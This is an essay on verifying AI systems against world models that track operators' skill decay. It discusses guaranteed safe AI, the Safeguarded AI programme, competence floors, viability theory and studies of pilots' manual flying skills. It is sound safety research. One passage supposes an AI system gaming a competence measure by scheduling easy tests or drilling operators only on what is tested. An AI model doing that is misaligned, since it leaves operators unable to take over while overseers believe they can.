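# Modelling human skill decay and lost institutional knowledge in world models used to verify AI safety

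## Background: safety checks against a world model, and people as the fallback

A world model is a mathematical description of how the world changes in response to an AI system's actions, including what is uncertain. Some AI safety researchers want to check an AI system's proposed actions against such a model and allow them only if the check shows that the risk of harm is low enough. The check can cover only a limited period, usually a short one.

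Much automation relies on people who are supposed to take over when it fails. They need practice to stay able to do that, and automation takes it away. Their skills decline over months or years, so a safety check that looks one day ahead can pass every day while they become less able to take over. One remedy is to include people's ability in the world model as a quantity that starts changing immediately, so that even a short check detects the decline.

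### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the family of approaches that work this way in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They criticise current practice because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its safety precautions within a day. The researchers want a standard closer to that of civil engineering, where a developer has to state how often a structure will fail and defend the figure.

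Their scheme has three parts. To see what each does, suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a town waterworks. The dose must be high enough to kill bacteria but low enough that the water is safe to drink.

The world model is a set of equations that predict the chlorine level at the tap from the dose, the flow and the quality of the river water. The safety specification formally defines which outcomes are acceptable. For example, it might require that the probability of the chlorine level leaving its safe band in the next 24 hours stay below one in a million. The verifier is a procedure that uses the equations to try to prove that the proposed dosing plan keeps within this limit. If the proof fails, the plan does not go ahead.

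One advantage of this arrangement is that nobody needs to understand the AI system, because the guarantee rests on the plan and the equations. However, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, and a proof covers nothing that the equations omit. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore make it part of their definition that the world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. Where feasible, the model should also be conservative, assuming the worst case within the stated uncertainty, which makes the guarantee safer but permits fewer actions.

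Formally, let S be the set of states the world can be in, A the set of actions and O the set of observations.

- A policy π is the AI system's way of choosing. It takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
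- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1. At the waterworks this could be the probability that the chlorine stays in its band.
- A verifier computes or estimates that value, and may return a range instead of a single number.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer lies in some permissible set, which at the waterworks would be everything above 0.999999.

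### State, verification window and nondeterminism

A state variable is a quantity the model carries from one moment to the next because future behaviour depends on it. The chlorine level and the volume of water in the tank are state variables, but the colour of the pump house is not. The function m takes only the present state and the present action, so the state has to include anything about the past that affects the future. If the time since the operators last ran the plant by hand matters, then that time, or something that summarises its effect, has to be a state variable. Otherwise the model treats a crew that practised yesterday the same as one that last practised three years ago.

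The verification window is the future period that one safety check covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could deploy an AI system for a limited period and verify it again before each renewal. If the new check fails, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. Short windows make the proof easier to find and limit the damage from errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will comply. With hourly steps and an ε of one in a thousand, numbers chosen only for illustration, this gives about 97.6% for a day and less than 0.02% for a year. These are lower bounds, since a model can be wrong without anything bad happening, but they give a good reason not to verify a year at a time.

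Nondeterminism means modelling a quantity as any value in a stated set, without probabilities, so that a proof must hold for every value. "A 30% chance of heavy rain tomorrow" is a probability, whereas a river flow known only to be between 200 and 300 litres a second is nondeterministic. The function m can represent both because it returns a set of distributions. Each distribution describes ordinary chance, and the set covers uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to.

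### People inside the world model

The waterworks model has no people in it yet. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can build a model of a person that is both accurate and readable. They note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic world model that specifies a set of possible behaviours for each person, some perhaps random. The verifier then has to establish safety for every behaviour in the set. They also allow a single system to mix levels of rigour, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of its social surroundings.

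This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but a lot depends on who chooses the set. If the set for a waterworks operator runs from "answers the alarm within two minutes" to "never answers", no plan that relies on the operator can pass. If someone instead sees that today's operators all answer within five minutes and makes that the limit, plans pass, but the proof becomes outdated as the operators change. Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same worry about testing: if drivers grow more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them, a good safety record over a million miles may no longer be a guide to future safety. They add that one should assume such shifts will happen.

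The model can avoid both problems by making the set of behaviours depend on the state, so that the set is narrow for a crew in good practice and wider for one out of practice. This requires a state variable for competence, defined as the probability that the people on duty handle a takeover safely. If several skills matter, the variable has one value for each. A takeover happens when automation fails, or someone withdraws it, and people must do the task.

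Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the possible objection that the world, especially the people in it, is too complicated to model in this way. The first two are that a world model can represent its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. Both apply to human skill. The third is that an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans only in a world regular enough to model. This answer helps less with skill loss, because operators can lose skill without anyone planning it, so the danger is not evidence that anyone can predict the loss well.

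### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build on these ideas has moved away from settings where operators stand by as a fallback. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs this £59 million programme, which Dalrymple directed at first and which ARIA describes on its page *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, set out in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

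Frontier AI then improved faster than the programme's designers had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning because he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive soon by default. ARIA later cancelled a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, and Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director.

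Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 of the programme's thesis (May 2026), redirects the £18 million once meant for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification, and makes cybersecurity the first application. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

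ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), starts with cybersecurity, offering £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs and for a separate team that tries to break it. It limits its argument to "pure cyber", the behaviour of code on hardware that an attacker can reach over a network or a bus, where an engineer can in principle characterise everything an attacker might exploit. That makes it a reasonable place to begin for a method that needs complete models. But it excludes social engineering and misconfigured systems, where people are the weak point, so the first results will probably teach little about how to model human operators. Energy dispatch, airspace management and water operations remain on Ammann's list of possible applications. According to a later version of the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency has yet to announce the teams from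 the first round of the cybersecurity call.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Psychologists studying industrial plants worked out how automation affects the people who serve as its fallback decades before anyone proposed to verify AI systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines plants where automatic control does the routine work and operators wait for abnormal conditions. Bainbridge observed that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot think how to automate. The operators' job becomes watching the plant and, on rare occasions, carrying out a difficult takeover.

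An operator who only monitors a process loses practice at controlling it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one sets it swinging around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially judging how strongly to act and when, so an expert who has spent his time monitoring may have become a novice again. He then has trouble telling whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy correction. Operators also usually take over because something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than ordinary running.

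Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge pointed out that people more easily recall what they use often, and that operators come to understand a process only by working with it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace this experience.

She also described a handicap unrelated to skill decay. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to act at once in an emergency doesn't have time to do this. Even a fully practised crew can therefore fail a takeover, and a model that tracks only long-term skill will overestimate the crew's chance of success.

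Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommended doing it automatically so that no operator has to take over, but an aircraft cannot shut down in flight. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

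The paper argues from other people's studies and from experience of industrial plants. It makes a good case that competence falls without practice and that the fall matters most in the hard cases, but it doesn't give the rate at which skill fades, which a verifier also needs to know.

### Three kinds of loss

"Losing the ability to take over" covers three different processes, and a model that merges them will get the timing wrong.

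**Skill decay** is a person's loss of a skill through lack of practice. Bainbridge described it in the expert who has become a novice again.

**Skills never acquired** become a problem when experienced operators leave and newcomers replace them. Bainbridge reported, as a concern and not a finding, that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Suppose ten operators work alone on shift, each with a competence of 0.95. Every year one of them retires and is replaced by a newcomer who has only ever watched the automation and has a competence of 0.60. After five years the average is 0.775, although no individual's competence has fallen. A refresher course would not fix this, because the newcomers never learned the missing skills.

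**Organisational forgetting** is the loss of institutional knowledge. Institutional knowledge is what an organisation can do because of its people, records, routines and tools together, beyond what any one member knows. At the waterworks, a logbook may contain the reason a certain valve has to stay half shut, and the night crew may have a settled way of dividing the work in an emergency. A reorganisation can wipe out both even if every operator still passes an individual test. Bainbridge's argument covers only operators and their successors, so organisational forgetting needs separate evidence.

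None of the eight worked examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give lists these losses, or human competence at all, in its world model. The self-driving car example comes closest, with models of people's behaviour, preferences and objectives. The world model for a medical diagnosis agent covers the human body and environmental factors, but not the doctors who would have to notice a wrong diagnosis. Ammann does not mention operators' skill or its decay either, though she does want tools that help people keep a grounded understanding of research that moves much faster than they are used to. These are only two documents from one circle of researchers, and a model elsewhere may already include long-term competence as a state variable. But an engineer who followed these two could easily build a waterworks model that tracks the chlorine and the water in the tank and assumes that the night crew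 can still run the plant.

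## Turning a delayed harm into a present change of state

A short safety check can catch a harm that is still years away, such as one caused by skill loss, if the harm has an early sign and the world model includes that sign.

1. A check with a verification window of one month counts only the harm that could happen in that month.
2. If operators stop practising today, most of the resulting harm comes years later, so the check leaves it out.
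3. Their competence, however, starts to fall within the month.
4. If competence is a state variable, the world model predicts its value at the end of the month.
5. The safety specification can set a minimum for that value, and the verifier can reject any plan that would take competence below it.

This minimum is a competence floor, and the specification requires the crew's competence to be at or above it at the end of every verification window. The verifier then only has to estimate how much competence the crew will lose this month, which is much easier than predicting accidents five years ahead.

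### A plant that an AI system runs

Suppose an AI system runs a plant, such as a waterworks, while the operators only watch. The numbers below are invented.

- Takeovers happen at random, 0.5 times a year on average, or once every 24 months.
- Competence starts at 0.98, so the operators would fail 2 takeovers in 100.
- Without practice, competence after t months is c(t) = 0.50 + 0.48 exp(−t/24). It falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly towards 0.50. Real skills may follow a different curve.

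For something to go wrong, a takeover has to happen and the operators have to fail it. In a month when competence is c, the probability of this is about (1 − c)/24. For a longer period, one adds up these small monthly risks to get a total H, and the probability of at least one failed takeover is then 1 − exp(−H). Over five years without practice,

H = (1/24) ∫₀⁶⁰ (0.50 − 0.48 exp(−t/24)) dt = (30 − 10.57)/24 ≈ 0.81,

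which gives a probability of about 55%. If competence had stayed at 0.98, H would have been 60 × 0.02/24 = 0.05, and the probability about 5%.

A longer window alone would therefore not help. A verifier with a five-year window and a fixed competence of 0.98 would report 5% and miss nearly all of the risk.

### Three verifiers for the same plan

Suppose the AI system proposes the same plan every month, in which it runs the plant and the operators don't practise. Three verifiers check the plan one month at a time, and each rejects it if the risk of a failed takeover that month exceeds 1%. They differ in how they treat the operators' competence.

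- The fixed verifier assumes that competence stays at 0.98.
- The tracking verifier calculates competence from the curve.
- The floor verifier also calculates competence from the curve, and requires it to be at least 0.90 at the end of the month.

The table shows their verdicts for a crew that never practises, as if the plan went ahead every month regardless.

| Month | Competence at month's end | True risk in the month | Fixed verifier | Tracking verifier | Floor verifier |
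| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.12% | passes | passes | passes |
| 4 | 0.906 | 0.35% | passes | passes | passes |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.42% | passes | passes | rejects |
| 15 | 0.757 | 0.99% | passes | passes | rejects |
| 16 | 0.746 | 1.03% | passes | rejects | rejects |
| 60 | 0.539 | 1.90% | passes | rejects | rejects |

The fixed verifier reports 0.02/24, or about 0.08%, every month and never rejects the plan. Its monthly figures add up to about 5% over five years, one eleventh of the true risk.

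The tracking verifier calculates the risk correctly each month, but it rejects the plan late. The monthly risk reaches 1% when (1 − c)/24 = 0.01, which means a competence of 0.76, when the operators would fail about one takeover in four. The crew's competence falls to that level after 24 ln(0.48/0.26) ≈ 14.7 months, so the plan passes fifteen times before the verifier rejects it.

Experience at the plant would probably not have revealed the problem sooner. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring an AI system while it runs for signs that the world model is inaccurate. But takeovers are so rare here that a plant has a 54% chance of going fifteen months without one, which would leave it with no record to compare with the assumed 0.98.

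The floor verifier rejects the plan much earlier. Competence falls to 0.90 after 24 ln(0.48/0.40) ≈ 4.4 months, so the plan passes four times and fails for the window that ends at month 5. The risk during that month is 0.42%, less than half the limit, but the plan fails because the crew would end the month with competence below the floor.

A different plan could still pass. Suppose a month of practice brings competence back to 0.98. The AI system could then run the plant for four months, give the operators a month of practice, and repeat the cycle. Competence would never fall below 0.90, and the five-year risk would be about 15%, even if the practice had no effect until the last day of the month.

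### Why a better constant does not fix the model

The fixed verifier's figure of 0.98 is correct on the first day. The only problem might seem to be the number, which someone could replace with a more realistic one.

The average competence over the five years is 0.68. If the model used this average as a constant, the verifier would report a risk of about 1.3% every month and reject the plan from the start, when the true risk is 0.12%. It would also reject the plan that includes practice, because practice would not change the modelled competence.

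Nondeterminism doesn't help either if the model leaves out the crew's history. If the set runs from 0.50 to 0.98, the worst value gives a monthly risk of about 2.1%, so every plan again fails, with or without practice. A model without competence as a state variable can be accurate on average or conservative, but it can't distinguish a plan that preserves skill from one that destroys it.

The future depends on the crew's history, which the state does not record. A crew that last practised three years ago has a competence of 0.61, but if the state contains only instrument readings, the model has to make the same predictions for it as for a crew with a competence of 0.98.

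Mathematicians say that such a state lacks the Markov property, which holds when the past adds nothing to a prediction once the present state and action are known. Adding competence to the state restores the property in this example. One number is enough because the crew's loss over the next month depends only on its competence now:

competence next month = 0.50 + 0.96 × (competence now − 0.50).

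How a crew reached 0.90 makes no difference here, but it might with another decay curve, and the model would then need a second variable, such as the time since the last practice.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect "relevant to the safety specification". If the specification only limits failed takeovers this month, the crew's competence at the end of the month can look irrelevant, and an engineer could leave it out and still seem to comply. Adding a competence floor to the specification prevents this, because the model has to include any variable that the specification mentions.

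### Where the floor comes from

Nothing in the monthly check says that the floor should be 0.90. To choose it, someone has to think about the long run.

If competence never falls below a floor f, then H over five years is at most 60(1 − f)/24, or 2.5(1 − f). A floor of 0.90 limits the five-year risk to 22%. If people will accept a risk of only 10%, the floor has to be about 0.958, and the plan without practice fails in its second month instead of its fifth.

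This calculation requires choosing an acceptable five-year risk and forecasting how often takeovers will happen. If they turn out to happen once a year instead of once every two years, a floor of 0.90 allows a five-year risk of 39%. Every monthly proof would still be valid, even though the plant would be much more dangerous than intended.

The floor moves the problem of looking far ahead from the verifier to the specification, where it remains unsolved. I think this is still progress, because people can now see the judgement and argue about it.

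Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally set the criteria for acceptable risk, and that regulators and the public can challenge assumptions that a developer has to write down. A stated floor of 0.90, based on a forecast of one takeover every two years, is easier to challenge than an unwritten assumption.

Keeping the tracking verifier and tightening its monthly limit might be a simpler remedy, but whether it has the same effect as a floor depends on the takeover rate. In this example, a limit of 0.42% has almost the same effect as a floor of 0.90. If the automation improved so that takeovers happened only once in twenty years, the monthly risk would never rise above 0.21%. The tighter limit would then never stop the plan, even though the operators would lose just as much skill.

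Whether this matters is debatable. The five-year risk is now about 8%, and a crew that takes over less often arguably needs less skill. The case for the floor is that an average takeover rate can hide rare events, such as a cyberattack that forces many plants to withdraw their AI systems in the same week. The floor protects against these because it does not depend on the takeover rate, but the plant has to pay for practice it may never need, much as in Bainbridge's last irony.

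### What a time-bounded guarantee leaves out

A one-month guarantee doesn't cover what happens afterwards, so a plan can meet every requirement until the last day and still leave a pipe that will burst the next morning. The danger is greater if the AI system searches for the cheapest plan that passes. Practice costs money during the month but brings most of its benefit later, so the cheapest plan will usually leave it out.

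A time limit is still worth accepting because it makes the proof easier and may make the AI system safer. If the system's objective depends only on what happens before the deadline, the system gains nothing from acquiring money or influence that would be useful only afterwards.

Leaving next month's risk to next month's check answers the objection only if a safe plan still exists by then. Actions taken this month can stay within this month's risk limit and still leave no safe plan for the next.

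A better reply is to put a condition on the state at the end of the window. A week-long car hire contract requires the customer to return the car undamaged and with a full tank. The owner doesn't need to predict who will hire the car next or where they will drive it. A competence floor works the same way, by requiring the AI system to leave the crew fit for whatever comes after the window.

This reply works only to the extent that the end-state condition covers everything that will matter later. A contract that covers fuel but not brakes leaves the next customer in danger. Similarly, a competence floor does not help a plant that has run out of spare parts.

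The condition also brings back part of the problem that the time limit removed, because it gives the AI system a reason to influence the people whose competence it covers. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm closely in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. If a test score stands in for competence, the system could schedule easy tests or drill the operators only in what the test covers. Either would keep the score above the floor even if the operators' actual competence fell below it.

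### What happens when a check fails

Rejecting a plan may not be safe at a plant whose backup is its crew, although rejection has looked safe so far.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can safely disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, and conclude that such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. At the plant, the operators are the backup, so withdrawing the automation means they have to take over.

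The tracking verifier rejects the plan for month 16 because the risk would be 1.03%. If the plant responds by switching the AI system off, operators with a competence of 0.757 have to take over at once. They fail with a probability of 24%, which is more than twenty times the risk of the month of automation that the verifier rejected.

The floor verifier does better, but it doesn't make an abrupt switch-off safe. At the end of month 4, the crew would have a 9.4% chance of failing such a takeover, while another month of automation carries a risk of 0.42%. A failed check should therefore lead to a different plan, in which the operators practise while the AI system stands by to help. The floor makes the check fail while this plan is still possible.

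In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup system its own specification and world model. A competence floor extends this approach to a backup made up of people.

Skill loss also distorts specifications that compare the AI system with an alternative. Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. If "doing nothing" means switching the AI system off today, the comparison becomes more favourable to the system as the operators get worse. After five years without practice, they would have a 46% probability of failing to take over if it were switched off, whereas keeping it on for another month carries a risk of 1.9%. The system would pass easily because the operators had lost their skill.

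The specification could compare the AI system with a plant whose operators have stayed in practice. That baseline stays the same however long the automation runs, so the loss of skill counts against the plan that caused it.

### Recoverable states and viability theory

A floor is useful only if a crew at the floor can still recover. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, gives a way to find which states allow this. It treats a state as safe only if some safe continuation exists from it.

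The theory starts with a set K of acceptable states. Some of these states are traps because the system will eventually leave K from them, whatever anyone does. Removing all the traps leaves the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in K forever. The related recoverable set contains the states from which the system can return to a chosen target, such as a fully practised crew, without leaving K on the way.

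K and its kernel can differ in the plant example. Let K contain every competence of at least 0.764, the lowest level at which another month of automation keeps the risk within 1%. Suppose the plant has no simulator, so operators can practise only by running the real plant, and the manager allows this only if their competence is at least 0.85. A month of practice still restores their competence to 0.98.

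A crew at 0.84 is in K, and its monthly risk is only about 0.7%. But the manager won't let it practise, so its competence can only fall. It will pass seven more monthly checks and fail the eighth, and nobody can prevent this under the plant's rules. The states below 0.85 together form an absorbing state, which the model cannot leave once entered.

An engineer can find the kernel by working backwards:

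1. Start with all the states in K, here a competence of 0.764 or more.
2. Remove every state from which no permitted action leads to a state that remains. A crew below 0.776 can't practise, and a month of automation would take it below 0.764, so this step removes it.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The second round raises the boundary to 0.787, and the seventh raises it to 0.85. The process stops there because a crew at 0.85 can practise and return to 0.98. The kernel therefore runs from 0.85 to 0.98, which in this example is also the recoverable set for a fully practised crew.

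This gives the competence floor a firmer basis. If every window must end inside the kernel, there is always a safe plan for the next window that also ends inside the kernel. A one-month check can therefore support a guarantee with no end date, as long as the model is right. The floor of 0.90 lies inside the kernel and leaves a margin of 0.05 for errors, but the margin a real plant needs would depend on the uncertainty in the decay rate.

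If the model is nondeterministic, a state belongs to the kernel only if some course of action works for every value in the stated set, including the fastest possible decay.

Viability theory still requires judgement about the future, because someone has to choose K. A limit of 1% a month is lenient, since a plant that ran exactly at that limit for five years would have a 45% chance of at least one failed takeover. The calculation also assumes that practice will always be available and effective. If the last good instructor retires, the crew may no longer be able to get back to 0.98, in which case states that were in the kernel drop out of it.

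Computing the kernel also becomes harder as the state gains variables. With one variable, an engineer can divide competence into 100 levels and examine each one. Five skills with 100 levels each give ten billion combinations, before the model includes the plant.

For large systems it may be easier to look for a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find. Ammann lists several kinds that the Safeguarded AI programme aims to support in its tools. One is the barrier function, which assigns a number to every state so that acceptable states get zero or less and forbidden states get more than zero. The proof then has to show that no permitted action moves the number across zero.

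For the plant, the function could be 0.90 minus competence. The verifier has to confirm that every plan it passes keeps this value at or below zero for the next month. The plan without practice does this for four months, but in the fifth it would raise the value to 0.01, so the proof fails.

Another kind of certificate on Ammann's list, the reach-avoid supermartingale, suits systems that involve chance. It is a function of the state whose expected value keeps falling until the system reaches its target, and it gives a lower bound on the probability of getting there without passing through a forbidden state. This fits recovery well, since practice doesn't help every crew equally. Ammann proposes having AI search for such certificates and keeping the program that checks them small, so that people have to trust only the checker.

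## Choosing which human skills to track

The plant in the last section had a single number for competence. A real crew needs several skills to get through a takeover, and these may fade at different speeds. Every extra state variable makes verification harder, and practice costs money, so an engineer has to decide which skills are worth tracking.

### A procedure for selecting skills

1. List the takeovers that the safety specification depends on. For each one, record what sets it off, how often it happens, how long the crew have, and which instruments still work.
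2. Break each takeover into skills. Five usually cover it: noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing it, deciding what to do, handling the equipment by hand, and repairing what has failed.
3. Estimate how much the probability of harm rises if the crew lose one skill and keep the others. Track the skill if the rise is large enough to matter.

In step 1, an engineer could easily list only the total loss of automation and miss cases where people need their skills even though the automation has not failed completely. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a China Airlines accident in which the first officer, flying an approach by hand, accidentally selected the mode for breaking off a landing. The crew then switched on the autopilot and failed to recognise that it was trimming the nose upwards.

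For step 3, suppose the waterworks has two kinds of takeover, again with invented numbers. In a false reading, the chlorine sensor drifts and the AI system uses the wrong figure to set the dose, but no alarm sounds. This happens 0.3 times a year, and the crew have to notice the fault, diagnose it and then control the dose by hand. In an outage, the AI system stops and an alarm sounds. This happens 0.2 times a year, and the crew only have to control the dose by hand.

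Let n be the probability that the crew notice a fault, d the probability that they diagnose it once they have noticed it, and h the probability that they handle the dosing safely once they know what is wrong. The expected number of failed takeovers a year is

F = 0.3(1 − ndh) + 0.2(1 − h).

All three skills belong in the model because a fall in any one of them raises F. When all three are at 0.99, F is about 0.011. If either noticing or diagnosing alone falls to 0.60, F rises to 0.126. If handling alone falls to 0.60, F rises to 0.204.

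By contrast, suppose the crew need to work out a chlorine dose on paper only if the AI system and the control-room computers fail together, once in a thousand years. A fall in their chance of success from 0.99 to 0.60 would then add about 0.0004 failed takeovers a year, and the engineer could leave the skill out of the model.

Some skills need to be split further. Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009 after faulty airspeed readings caused the automation to hand control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* recounts that investigators listed a lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude among the causes. A single "handling" variable that rose with every practice landing would have missed this gap. It is reasonable to use separate variables for two skills if different takeovers need them or different kinds of practice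 maintain them.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Airline pilots provide the best evidence on which skills survive automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and removed parts of the automation. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it.

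To test handling, the researchers had the pilots fly by hand both with the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make, and with only the basic instruments. Only 2 of the 16 said they practised flying the second way even sometimes, but the group still did fairly well. On the final approach without the flight director, the pilots missed 3 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots and none of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet.

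The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one hand-flown condition, compared with 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's table lists the 12 errors under the condition without the flight director, but its text places them in the condition with it.

The pilots did worse at navigation, and only one made no errors. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, something none of them ever practised. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the beacon, and 15 reached it. But seven misplaced the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum height.

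The researchers concluded that the pilots still knew how to work the radios. Their serious errors came when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to build a picture of the situation and keep updating it, which he described as intellectual work.

The team also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases, but they cross-checked other instruments in only 36 and correctly diagnosed the fault in 37, often too late. Twelve pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. Fifteen followed a false airspeed reading until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 pilots set it off at least four times.

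The pilots performed differently at noticing faults and at diagnosing them, which is a reason to give each skill its own variable. People in a simulator expect trouble, so the results probably overstate how well pilots notice faults on an ordinary flight. When the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about, 20% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight while the automation was flying, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments.

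Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation does lose the skill of doing it themselves. They may be right, but they tested only 16 pilots, once each, so we can't tell whether inattention caused the loss of skill or whether weaker pilots also concentrate less.

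No one tested these pilots earlier in their careers or compared them with a group in regular practice, so the experiment measured how good each skill was, and any loss has to be inferred. The gap between handling and navigation may come partly from differences in practice, since 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, while none ever navigated by beacon.

### Recent practice and total experience

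Other researchers have compared pilots who practise more with pilots who practise less. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737-300 simulator, straight after a routine licence check that none had failed. They flew in a crosswind with one engine off and no working autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. They had to follow the instrument landing system, a radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway, and then abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway.

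An examiner rated 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak. Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any measure of performance, but the number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month did matter, especially for airspeed. Pilots who had flown more of them held their speed more steadily. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent manual approaches and variation in speed was −0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steady their speed was.

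Long experience with older, less automated aircraft had a weaker effect. It was associated with gentler control movements in parts of the exercise, but not with closer control of the aircraft's path or speed. Ebbatson found that twelve of his 74 performance measures were related to recent practice at the usual threshold, where about four would be expected by chance. The overall pattern is therefore more convincing than most of the individual correlations.

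These pilots mostly flew short routes, and Ebbatson suggested repeating the test with long-haul pilots, who get fewer chances to land. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups by fleet and rank. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, later analysed the same flights for how the pilots moved the controls, and gave these averages for the groups:

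| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Total flight hours | Years since flight school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

Each pilot flew an approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that fleet was the strongest predictor of how far a pilot strayed from the beam, and that long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

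Comparing pilots by both fleet and rank is more informative than comparing only old and young pilots. If time since flight school explained the difference in skill, the short-haul captains should have flown worse than the long-haul first officers. The main weakness is that the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots the much heavier A340, so some of the difference may come from the aircraft. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledge this, but point out that Airbus designed the two types to handle alike.

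In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared the two extremes of practice, 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical error was about 2.5 times as large sideways and 2.3 times as large vertically. Seven captains and two first officers broke the limits for a pilot's licence at some point in the approach. The captains were also twenty years older on average, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice.

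### Why the studies seem to disagree about handling

Casner and colleagues concluded that handling skills were mostly intact, while the other researchers concluded that they erode. Much of this disagreement comes from how they measured performance. Casner's team counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured the average distance from the ideal path. The long-haul captains' results could support either conclusion, because they were less than half as precise as the first officers, but 20 of the 27 stayed within the licensing limits.

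Task difficulty also matters. A rusty pilot can safely make fewer errors when flying with one engine in a crosswind than during a routine arrival. Even the 747 pilots had trouble controlling speed in the missed approach, and among Ebbatson's pilots, recent practice predicted speed control better than it predicted other aspects of performance.

Handling may itself be partly a mental skill. Expert pilots told Ebbatson in interviews that they flew by predicting what the aircraft would do next, which left them attention to spare. If the ability to predict fades while the hand movements survive, a pilot will still fly an easy approach well but will fly a hard one badly. This explanation would fit all the results, but Ebbatson concedes that his experiment could not show directly that pilots' mental skills had faded.

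The disagreement is also smaller than the headlines suggest, because Casner and colleagues reported some rustiness and recommended more practice. For a safety specification, the large errors in their study are closer to what causes harm. But a loss of precision may appear first, and a short verification window needs early signs. An engineer could therefore define handling as the probability of staying within safe limits in the hardest takeover on the list, and use precision as evidence of that probability.

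Every study here tested different people at one point in time. A better experiment would follow the same pilots as they move from short-haul to long-haul flying, and test them on easy and hard approaches using both kinds of measure. Ebbatson proposed following pilots through a change of aircraft, but warned that this would take many resources and that participants would drop out.

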